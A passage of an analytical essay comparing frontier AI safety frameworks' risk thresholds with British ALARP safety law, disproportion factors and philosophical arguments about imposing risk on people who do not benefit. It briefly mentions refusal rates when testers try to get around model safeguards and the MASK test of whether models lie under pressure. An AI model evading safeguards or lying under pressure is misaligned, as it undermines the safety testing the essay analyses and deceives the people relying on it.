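Meta's April framework gives some numbers, which is one reason to agree with Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it is significantly more rigorous than the original. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten tries at each, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is moderate or lower. For biology, Meta gives an illustrative standard for a test of requests that could support weapons development. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time,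 and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A model could meet this standard and still give unsafe answers to a fifth of ordinary requests and three-fifths of those made with such methods. Meta may demand more where the model or its release is riskier.

xAI has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. The June 2026 version contains neither figure. The honesty criterion was a poor one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.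 Still, critics could see that the number was a bad one, whereas they can say much less about "acceptable".

These percentages measure how a model behaves in a test, and none of them is a risk threshold. Estimating risk from a refusal rate also requires estimating how many people will try, how often they can try again, and what they could do with an answer. Someone whom a model refuses 95% of the time may rephrase the question twenty times.

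Google DeepMind comes closest to listing what "acceptable" depends on. Its staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely they will release the model, how often similar events have happened, and what other companies' models can already do. They reason that if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing their own probably adds little risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". For models that greatly assist cyberattacks, it judges that the harm to innovation from security measures beyond its recommended level would probably outweigh the benefits.

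Comparing a model with its rivals makes the choice of baseline important. OpenAI compares what a novice can do with a model to what they could do with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind defines its critical capabilities against a world without generative AI, but considers today's models when judging the remaining risk. Microsoft considers how much a model helps beyond current tools, including models that anyone can download. If the baseline includes each new model on the market, each release can seem to add little risk, even if the total increase is large. Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which developers also include the models they expect competitors to release. Each developer could then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

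METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting development in eight of them. Microsoft, for example, promises to pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. These promises resemble the unacceptable region in British regulation, but they lack a boundary that someone outside the company could check.

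### Should developers state a risk threshold?

Koessler and colleagues argue that a stated limit would make it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It would also make different dangers comparable. If a company measures both cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can see whether it is spending heavily on the smaller risk. A regulator that limits the risk also does not have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

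A company could base a capability threshold on a risk threshold by choosing a risk limit, modelling how a capability leads to harm, and working out which capability would push the risk over the limit. In the invented example above, a company with a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year could work out how capable a model can become before safeguards that stop 95% of attempts are no longer enough. The company would run the same tests, but it would have a reason for where it set the threshold.

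The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers often don't understand why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

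A limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and with this much uncertainty a low estimate is easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor decides the final figure. These measures would help, but a regulator can check an estimate only if it has the expertise to make one itself.

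Another objection is that a general-purpose technology has too many uses for its maker to answer for all the consequences, just as electricity companies are not responsible for everything people do with electricity. The reply is to limit the scope of the threshold, which might cover large-scale harm from single events but not, for example, the effects on workers displaced by AI.

People disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference. Regulators usually copy limits from other industries or look at risks that people already take. Few have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Shipping regulators tried to do so. They calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death and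 applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor guide for AI if much of its value lies in scientific advances that nobody pays for directly.

Leaving the number out does not avoid the disagreement, because, as Koessler and colleagues observe, companies already choose a limit implicitly whenever they release a model. The problem with estimates is more serious, since a precise limit combined with a bad estimate can make a dangerous model look safe. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This seems right. A developer could easily publish the limit it has in mind and the estimate it compares with that limit, so that others could argue about both.

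### Attempts to supply the numbers

In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for intolerable risk in eight areas, from weapons to socioeconomic disruption. They advised developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce. The same year, SaferAI, a French non-profit, proposed that developers first state their risk tolerance, then use it to set which test results trigger safeguards and what standard those safeguards must meet.

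SaferAI also tried to produce the estimates, publishing nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, judged how these quantities would vary with an AI system's scores on hacking tests, and a simulation combined their judgements. This links test scores to risk, which the companies' percentages do not do. But the inputs are largely opinions, so the results are better suited to comparing AI systems or safeguards than to showing that a risk is below a fixed limit.

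Independent graders do not seem to require a numerical risk limit for a good grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers in six areas of safety. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of external testers. It gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. A company can therefore rank first for risk assessment even if its framework does not define how much risk is acceptable.

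### One researcher's estimate and the British limit

The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%.

A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, because a 98.95% chance of survival each year gives a 90% chance of surviving all ten. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of death would be at least 1.05% a year. The British limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%, so Hubinger's estimate is at least 105 times the limit.

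There are good reasons not to rely on this figure. It is one person's judgement, not based on a record of similar events. It also covers AI as a whole, whereas the British limit applies to each site. If ten developers contributed equally, each would be responsible for about ten times the limit, but nobody knows how to divide the risk in practice. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, so most of the estimated risk must come from later models. Spreading it evenly over time makes the current risk look higher than Hubinger thinks it is.

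The gap is wide enough to remain even if some of these caveats hold. AI as a whole would meet the limit only if the chance of extinction over the decade were no more than about 0.1%, a hundredth of Hubinger's minimum. The British line for societal risk would be stricter. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow a chance of about 1 in 800 billion a year, but HSE did not design it for such a case and nobody could show that a technology met it. The comparison suggests that a British-style limit would matter for models that developers have not yet built, though it gives no reason to think that any model now in use exceeds one. Developers could still settle on a figure before they know what those future models can do.

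## The ALARP test for when risk reduction may stop

A limit on risk gives an operator no reason to reduce risk further once its plant is under the limit. In Britain, the duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) provides that reason. Parliament has not defined "reasonably practicable", so the courts have defined it, most importantly in a case about a death in a coal mine.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

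A miner named Edwards died when part of an underground roadway gave way, and the claim over his death reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, an owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that securing them had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines, argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much.

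Lord Justice Asquith's explanation in *Edwards v National Coal Board* became the standard test. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". It may refuse a safety measure only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), guidance from the British pipeline operators' association UKOPA, includes another passage from the case, which adds that cost should weigh less as the risk grows.

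HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the cost. Under ALARP, it must also adopt measures that cost somewhat more than they are worth, and may stop reducing risk only when the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

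The burden of proof matters as much as the weighting, because the operator has to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable and loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same rule to criminal prosecutions. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guidance for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reduces the operator's task to two questions: what more could it do, and why shouldn't it do it? An operator cannot answer that it can't afford a measure, because ONR holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size or resources.

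### Why good practice comes before calculation

Inspectors make most ALARP decisions without arithmetic, by comparing an operator's precautions with "relevant good practice", meaning the standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law. HSE arrives at these standards through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. An operator may use other precautions if it can show that they work at least as well.

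*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of major hazard sites, does not require operators to weigh the risk against the cost again, because whoever set the standard has already done so. HSE also does not allow cost-benefit analysis to be an operator's only argument or to undermine existing good practice, so a company cannot use it to justify omitting a precaution that the rest of its industry takes.

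HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice. If a few companies adopt a higher standard than the recognised one, HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce it on others until HSE has evaluated it. A company may also drop its own higher standard and return to the recognised one. The recognised standard can rise as technology improves, though an old plant doesn't always have to meet the standard for a new one.

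HSE notes that most guidance on good practice for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. For these risks, the operator may have to go back to first principles and compare the risk with the cost of reducing it.

### The calculation

Leaving injuries and other losses aside, an operator must take a safety measure unless:

*cost > disproportion factor × people exposed × yearly risk reduction × years × value of preventing a fatality*

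Multiplying the three middle terms gives the average number of deaths the measure would prevent. The value of preventing a fatality is the amount a government assigns, in cost-benefit analysis, to reducing risk by one expected death. British safety regulators take their value from the Department for Transport. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position, gives £1.25 million for 2003, and twice that for cancer. HSE used about £1.65 million for 2008, and the transport department's figure was about £2 million by the early 2020s. The American equivalent was $13.2 million in 2023.

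No court has ruled on what ratio of cost to benefit is gross, and HSE has not produced a formula for it. The usual starting points date from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested these factors:

| Who is at risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| Workers | Up to 3 |
| The public, at low risk | About 2 |
| The public, at higher risk | Around 10 |

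For major hazard sites, HSE uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, when the risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. In between, inspectors use their judgement. By contrast, HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant that will run for another 40 years. A new containment system would cut each neighbour's yearly risk of death from 5 in 100,000 to 2.5 in 100,000, preventing 1,000 × 0.000025 × 40 = 1 expected death. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 1, the operator must install the system if it costs up to £2 million. With a factor of 10, that rises to £20 million. The neighbours' current risk is half the British limit for the public, which supports a factor towards the upper end. If the system costs £12 million,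 the operator must install it with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 3.

The calculation is simplified. HSE lets operators discount future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which would reduce the two sums to about £1.5 million and £15 million. Operators can count lost profit as a cost, but if they will sell the same output later, they can count little more than the interest lost through the delay. They must also subtract any savings the measure brings them. The benefits can include avoided injuries, evacuations and clean-up costs.

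Rare disasters can justify little spending on prevention. UKOPA's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years to run. Eliminating the risk is worth only £8,200, or £82,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the £82,000 becomes £820,000. Operators therefore have to show how their answer changes with their assumptions.

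### What the test does for people who gain nothing

The formula has no term for the benefit the 1,000 neighbours receive from the plant or for their agreement to it. Its result is the same whether they get cheap electricity or nothing, and whether they voted for the plant or campaigned against it.

The disproportion factor does favour the people at risk. With a factor of 10, the operator must spend up to ten pounds for each pound's worth of their safety. The factor depends more on how large the risk is than on how people came to bear it. Locke's factor was up to 3 for workers, who took the job and earn a wage from it, but about 2 for members of the public at low risk, who did not choose it.

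If the containment system costs £25 million, the operator may refuse it and keep the money, leaving the neighbours with one more expected death over 40 years. That may be a sensible use of resources, but the calculation includes no reason why these particular people should bear the risk.

Ignoring benefits also protects the neighbours, because the operator cannot skip a precaution by arguing that the country badly needs its electricity. ONR currently believes it has no lawful power to weigh factors such as "keeping the lights on". Fingleton objected to this restriction in his 2025 review of nuclear regulation. One reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, yet ONR cannot consider that in individual decisions. The UK government has promised legislation that would let ONR consider climate, growth and national security.

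### The dispute over gross disproportion

Fingleton's review also recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) links the recommendation to a 2011 Supreme Court case in which one judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for the change. If courts took "proportionate" to mean an even balance between cost and benefit, the factor would fall to 1, and the most the operator in the example could be required to spend would fall from £20 million to £2 million.

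The UK government's response was more limited. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry while maintaining the level of protection, to consult by summer 2026 and to finish by the end of the year. The wider programme has been slow, and Wangmo reported at the end of September that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations.

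The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may go further. In mid-2026 it proposed to stop requiring nuclear plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power* (Frazin, 2026) reports that supporters of the change consider fixed dose limits less subjective and blame the principle for stifling the industry. Opponents worry that doses that are now low could rise to the limits without penalty. Both sides are probably right about what the principle does. It is harder to apply than a fixed limit, but without it operators would have no duty to reduce exposure that is already within the limit.

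### What people would pay for their own safety

The £2 million value comes from research into what people would pay for small improvements in their own safety, and is not the price of a life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death among them. The British figure goes back to a study in the late 1990s with fewer than 200 participants.

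The UK government's *Managing risks to the public*, guidance for officials who appraise policies, treats cost-benefit analysis as a way to find out how much society wants to spend on safety, given the other uses for that money. This works well if the people who pay are also the people protected. Suppose a town owns its power station, and its residents pay for safety measures through their bills. If they would pay at most £2 million to prevent a death, a measure that costs £20 million to prevent one takes money they would rather spend on something else.

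The reasoning is much weaker if the neighbours get no electricity and a distant company keeps the profits. The survey measures what people would give up to be safer, but here someone else wants to make the neighbours less safe, so the relevant question is how much they would demand before agreeing. People usually demand more than they would pay. The economists John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies of various goods in 2002 and found that, on average, people asked about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Income limits what someone can pay but not what they can demand, and some people would refuse at any price.

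A disproportion factor of 2 to 10 covers a gap of about this size, although regulators did not derive it that way. Even the right sum would not show that anyone had agreed to the risk. Someone who would pay only £20 for a slightly safer car has not given other people permission to endanger them for £20. The value of preventing a fatality is useful for deciding how to spend money on safety, and because Britain uses the same figure everywhere, poor neighbourhoods do not get less protection than rich ones. But it cannot justify imposing the risk in the first place. The argument that the neighbours would have agreed to the whole arrangement in advance is a moral one, and a survey about safety spending cannot supply it.

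### Starr on voluntary and involuntary risk

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much choice affects the risks people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the risk of death per hour of exposure with the estimated benefit for a range of activities, including voluntary ones such as hunting and skiing and others, such as electric power, that exposed people to risks they had little say in. Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones for a similar benefit.

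A disproportion factor of 10 and Starr's figure of 1,000 measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Starr compared how much risk people live with, whereas the disproportion factor concerns how much an operator must spend to remove some of it.

In 1975, Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked the data behind Starr's estimate and found that the results depended heavily on how the analyst handled the data. A more basic problem is that Starr inferred what people find acceptable from the risks they already lived with, when they may not have known about those risks or had the power to reduce them.

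Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) reports their survey of members of an Oregon civic group and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought that many of the existing risks were too high. They set stricter standards for involuntary risks, but also for risks that were unfamiliar, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic. Involuntary risks often have these features too, so the lack of choice may not explain the whole difference. The studies support treating imposed risks more strictly, but they don't provide a reliable multiplier.

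### Stopping rules in frontier safety frameworks

Most frontier safety frameworks let a developer stop reducing risk once it reaches a stated level, such as "acceptable". Whether the risk has reached that level does not depend on how the cost of the next safeguard compares with the risk it would remove. A developer could therefore reach the level and skip a cheap improvement that ALARP would require.

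Microsoft compares benefits with residual risk for the model as a whole. Suppose a model brings benefits worth £10 billion and its remaining risk is equivalent to a loss of £1 billion. It would easily pass Microsoft's comparison without a filter costing £1 million that would halve the risk, but ALARP would require the filter.

Google DeepMind's view is that security beyond its recommended level would hold back innovation too much. This comes closer to a cost test because it concerns whether to add another safeguard. Unlike the British test, it gives safety no extra weight, and it counts the loss to innovation in general, whereas UKOPA's checklist excludes costs to anyone but the operator.

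The nearest thing to a rule about good practice is Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safeguards where they are better than its own and it can do so at similar cost. This is stricter than British practice in one way, because a single competitor can raise the standard without a regulator endorsing it first. But it is much weaker overall in what it demands of a leader, because if no competitor does better, Anthropic doesn't have to make the next improvement, however little it would cost. ALARP requires an operator to look for further measures even if it is already the safest in its industry. The promise also compares cost with what a competitor pays, not with the risk to the public.

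The European Union's AI Act has a stricter stopping rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Providers must eliminate or reduce these systems' risks through design as far as "technically feasible". That is closer to "physically possible", which the court in Edwards considered too demanding. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but include no ALARP test.

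### When the neighbours are eight billion people

Reducing everyone's yearly risk of death by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. At £2 million per death prevented, the reduction would be worth £16 billion a year with a factor of 1 and £160 billion with a factor of 10. For the plant's 1,000 neighbours, the same reduction would be worth £2,000 a year with a factor of 1.

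This is a problem for the lower end of the British framework, where regulators usually leave a yearly risk of one in a million alone. Fingleton wanted the government to direct nuclear regulators to treat risks at or below that level as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. That is reasonable for a plant with 1,000 neighbours, but if the same rule were applied to a risk shared by everyone in the world, it could excuse a developer from a precaution that would prevent thousands of expected deaths a year. A cut-off for individual risk is safe only if few people are exposed or a separate test covers societal risk.

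The formula also gives the same result for 8,000 separate deaths each year as for a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies at once, because the expected number of deaths is the same. HSE gives more weight to hazards that could kill many people together, which in practice means a higher factor, but it is not considering anything like extinction. ONR expects operators to protect future generations as well as the present one, but the formula does not count the people who would never be born because of an extinction.

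Applying a British value to the whole world is also a choice. People in poorer countries would on average pay less for safety because they have less money. A value based on their incomes would give them less protection from a risk that others create, which is a good reason to keep a single figure.

### ALARP without probabilities or settled practice

ALARP seems to depend on recognised good practice and an estimate of the risk, and frontier AI lacks both. British regulators have faced both problems before, though less severely.

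For a new technology without relevant good practice, HSE expects the operator to follow whatever existing practice it can, then consider what more it could do, and presumes that the operator will do it. ONR likewise treats good practice as only a starting point in novel cases. But applying practice from a different design can go wrong. Fingleton describes how inspectors challenged a Japanese-designed reactor because it lifted spent fuel higher than Sizewell B, which had a lift limit of 30 centimetres and a fundamentally different layout. One suggested remedy was a ramp requiring a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

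AI developers already share some practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests and protecting their weights from theft. These count as good practice in the British sense only once someone other than the companies has judged them good enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models provides part of that judgement, but it leaves developers to define acceptable risk.

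ONR regards ALARP as primarily a qualitative judgement, so the lack of probabilities is less of an obstacle than it first appears. When uncertainty is large or the worst case could harm many people, HSE expects operators to implement measures that look reasonable on their face. It applies this precaution only where evidence or a plausible account of cause and effect suggests that serious harm might occur. Without that condition, imagining a disaster would be enough to justify demanding any safeguard.

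ALARP could fit into an AI safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer might make: that its AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the AI would behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, works through an argument that a model could not give much help with cyberattacks. It reports that the right level of confidence in the conclusion was hard to quantify, although trying to quantify it could improve the argument.

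AI safety cases aim to show that the risk is low enough. British nuclear operators must also write safety cases, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects them to explain why they have not done more to reduce the risk. An AI developer could do the same by listing the safeguards it considered and rejected, with the cost of each and the reason for rejecting it. The developer would not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and outsiders could see whether it had turned down any cheap safeguards.

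If a developer argues that a safety measure costs too much, an inspector could use the formula to calculate how much risk reduction would justify the cost. Suppose a better filter for dangerous requests would cost £160 million a year. With a value of £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 1, the filter is worth its cost if it prevents 80 expected deaths a year, which for eight billion people is a risk reduction of 1 in 100 million each. With a factor of 10, a reduction of 1 in a billion is enough. Nobody can measure changes that small, but the developer has the burden of proof. If the filter could plausibly stop an attack, the developer would have to give a good reason for thinking that the benefit is even smaller. It might show, for example, that attackers can easily get around the filter, or that the filter would block researchers who work on defences.

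This method is much less helpful for very large sacrifices, because the answer then depends on a probability that people already disagree about. Suppose a year's pause in development would cost a company £50 billion. With a factor of 1, the pause would have to prevent 25,000 expected deaths, or reduce each person's risk by 1 in 320,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk comes to more than 1% a year, so on that view the pause would be required even if it removed only a thousandth of one year's risk. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a billion would reject the pause even with a factor of 10.

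A pause might also delay new medicines and other public benefits. British practice leaves these losses out of the ALARP test because the operator does not bear them. That makes sense for deciding whether to fit another valve at a chemical works. But if a widely used technology is held back, the public may lose more in benefits than the company loses in profits, so a test that excludes the public's losses cannot settle whether to hold it back.

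## Moral arguments for exposing people who do not benefit

Suppose a plant makes cheap fuel that saves each of its 1 million customers £100 a year. Its 1,000 neighbours, none of them customers, each face a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by it, which is the British limit for the public. If the operator has taken every precaution that ALARP requires, a British regulator would probably let the plant run. The neighbours did not choose the remaining risk and do not benefit from it, so the operator owes them a reason for imposing it.

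The plant kills an average of one neighbour every ten years, or four over its 40-year working life. Philosophers and economists have proposed several kinds of reason for allowing such deaths, but some of these reasons would imply closing the plant.

### Adding up gains and losses

The simplest argument is that the customers gain far more than the neighbours lose. Britain values preventing a death at about £2 million. At that value, each neighbour's risk is equivalent to a loss of £200 a year, or £200,000 for all of them together. The customers' gain of £100 million is 500 times as large.

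The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave this reasoning its standard form in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which made grain cheaper and cost landlords money. He thought economists could show that repeal had made the country as a whole richer, but that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question.

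The plant passes easily. If each neighbour wanted £200 a year to put up with the risk, compensating them would cost each customer 20p a year. If the neighbours wanted seven times as much, in line with the usual gap between what people ask and what they would pay, it would cost £1.40. The plant would fail only if the neighbours asked for more than £100,000 a year on average. Strictly, it would also fail if one neighbour refused any sum, because the customers could not compensate everyone. Analysts avoid this result by using a standard value for every life, so they never find out what these neighbours would accept.

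Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, discusses a similar case in which a polluting factory in Sweden brings the whole population more economic benefit than harm to health. The people nearby bear all the health risk but get a much smaller share of the economic benefit. Hansson objects that adding up gains and losses ignores whose they are, so a large enough gain to some people can justify any loss to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an extreme example. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death causes 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each causes one. Anyone who only minimises expected deaths must expose the one person.

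Defenders of adding up gains and losses across people can reply that governments make thousands of such decisions, and that always choosing the option with the best total will save the most lives in the long run. Hansson accepts this argument for frequent events such as road accidents, where random variation averages out, but not for rare catastrophes. Even for frequent events, a low total number of deaths does not show that the losses are spread across the population. If companies build plants where land is cheap, the same people may bear the losses each time.

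The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers another defence, arguing that cost-benefit analysis corrects people's mistakes about danger. The philosopher Andreas Christiansen accepts that it corrects false beliefs but denies that this justifies the rest of the method (as reported in Erman and Möller, *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, 2018). The neighbours may know that their risk is 1 in 10,000 and still object to bearing it for other people's cheap fuel.

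The Kaldor-Hicks test can show whether the plant creates enough value to compensate its neighbours. But if full compensation would cost each customer £1.40, such a low cost seems a better reason to pay the neighbours than to leave them uncompensated.

### A right against risk

If the neighbours have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right not to be put at risk of being killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm would itself violate someone's rights. If any chance is enough, each neighbour can veto the plant, but anyone can also veto anyone else's driving. Hayenhjelm and Wolff call this the "problem of paralysis" in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012). Samuel Scheffler and Christopher Schroeder had pointed to it in the 1980s, according to Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012).

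One solution is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick objected that traditional theories of rights have no such minimum for harm itself, since stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Hansson notes that a theory could treat a small chance of a large harm differently from a small harm. But the idea of a right doesn't determine where the threshold should be, so it has to be set on other grounds, as the British limit was.

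The other solution is to deny that the right is absolute. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished between infringing a right and violating it, which means infringing it without justification. Someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it. The plant might likewise infringe its neighbours' rights without violating them if its justification is good enough, though it might then owe them compensation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) finds serious practical problems with both solutions. If every infringement calls for compensation, for example, a motorist might owe a tiny sum to everyone on every street. Holm concludes that the problem of paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can explain which level of risk matters morally.

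Steigleder tries to do this by also considering the rights of the people who impose risks. Some activities, such as ordinary driving, are so much a part of daily life that banning them would restrict everyone's freedom too much. Others would harm the well-being of the people exposed too much if they were generally permitted, so each case needs a sufficient reason. The plant seems to be of the second kind. Nobody's freedom depends on running a plant that endangers 1,000 people, and saving £100 is a weak reason for doing so. The neighbours can therefore object to the plant without having to object to every car, although many cases in between still require judgement.

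### What is wrong with a risk that comes to nothing

Over 40 years, about 996 of the neighbours will not be killed by the plant. It is less obvious that the operator has done anything to them.

Steigleder sets out the main positions. Claire Finkelstein holds that a risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury that follows. Stephen Perry disagrees. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work become seriously ill. In Perry's view, each man either has the characteristics that make the toxin dangerous to him or doesn't. The 25% figure describes the group and reflects our ignorance about the individuals, so the risk does no additional damage to a man who was never going to fall ill. Perry still thinks imposing a risk can infringe rights, because people have an interest in their health and lives being secure as well as in not losing them.

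John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, agrees that risks are not harms but explains the wrong differently, arguing that imposing a risk reduces people's autonomy by taking away safe options. Before the plant opened, a neighbour could spend the evening at home without this danger. Now that option is gone, even if the neighbour never knows it. Someone who shares Perry's view of risk could answer that for most of the 996 the evening at home was in fact safe. But people have to plan their lives with the information they can get, and on that information an evening at home is no longer safe.

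Oberdiek's account fits the plant case better than an account based on fear, because the operator could prevent fear by keeping the danger secret. It also suggests that the wrong is greater when people cannot easily get away, since a resident who can move to a similar house a mile down the road has lost less than one who cannot sell.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

If all 1,000 neighbours freely agreed to the risk, most of these objections would disappear. But requiring everyone's actual consent gives each neighbour a veto, and the last one to agree could demand almost the whole £100 million. Hansson warns that requiring such consent in general would create "a society of stalemates", in which people could stop each other from driving or heating their homes with coal.

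People give tacit consent by their conduct instead of by saying so. The operator might argue that the neighbours have consented in this way because they know about the plant and have chosen to stay. This is plausible only if they understand the risk, could leave without unreasonable hardship, and know that others will take staying as agreement. Someone who bought a house beside the existing plant at a discount comes close to meeting these conditions, but someone who already lived there when the plant was built, and whose house then lost half its value, doesn't. David Hume made a similar point about government in 1748. He compared a poor man who can't afford to leave his country to someone carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

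Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, usually ones that stop them from favouring themselves. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing social arrangements while assuming that they had an equal chance of being anyone. In the plant example, each person would have about a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a neighbour. Almost anyone would accept the resulting expected gain of £99.90 a year in return for a risk of death of about 1 in 10 million, which is valued at 20p using the British figure.

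John Rawls imagined people making a similar choice without knowing the probabilities, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Here the neighbours have the worst position, and the plant makes it worse. Rawls meant his argument for a society's basic institutions, not for individual plants, but the contrast shows how much the answer depends on the way the imagined people decide. Hansson concludes that nobody has shown how people who approach risk differently would reach agreement. If they all use the same rule, that rule determines the answer, so their agreement adds no further support.

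Another, simpler difficulty is that the neighbours know where they live. Telling them that they would have accepted the plant if they had not known may give them a reason to think it fair, but they still haven't agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He calls the problem of determining what overrides it the exemption problem, and approaches it through five rules, each correcting a fault in the one before.

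| A person may be exposed to a risk only if … | Would the rule allow the plant? |
|---|---|
| 1. a greater benefit, to anyone, outweighs it | Yes |
| 2. a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | No |
| 3. rule 2 is met, or several people run the same risk under a system that benefits that person more than it endangers them | No, because the customers don't run this risk |
| 4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | Perhaps, if the neighbours gain enough from other activities |
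| 5. rule 4 is met and the system is equitable | Perhaps, if the neighbours also get a fair share |

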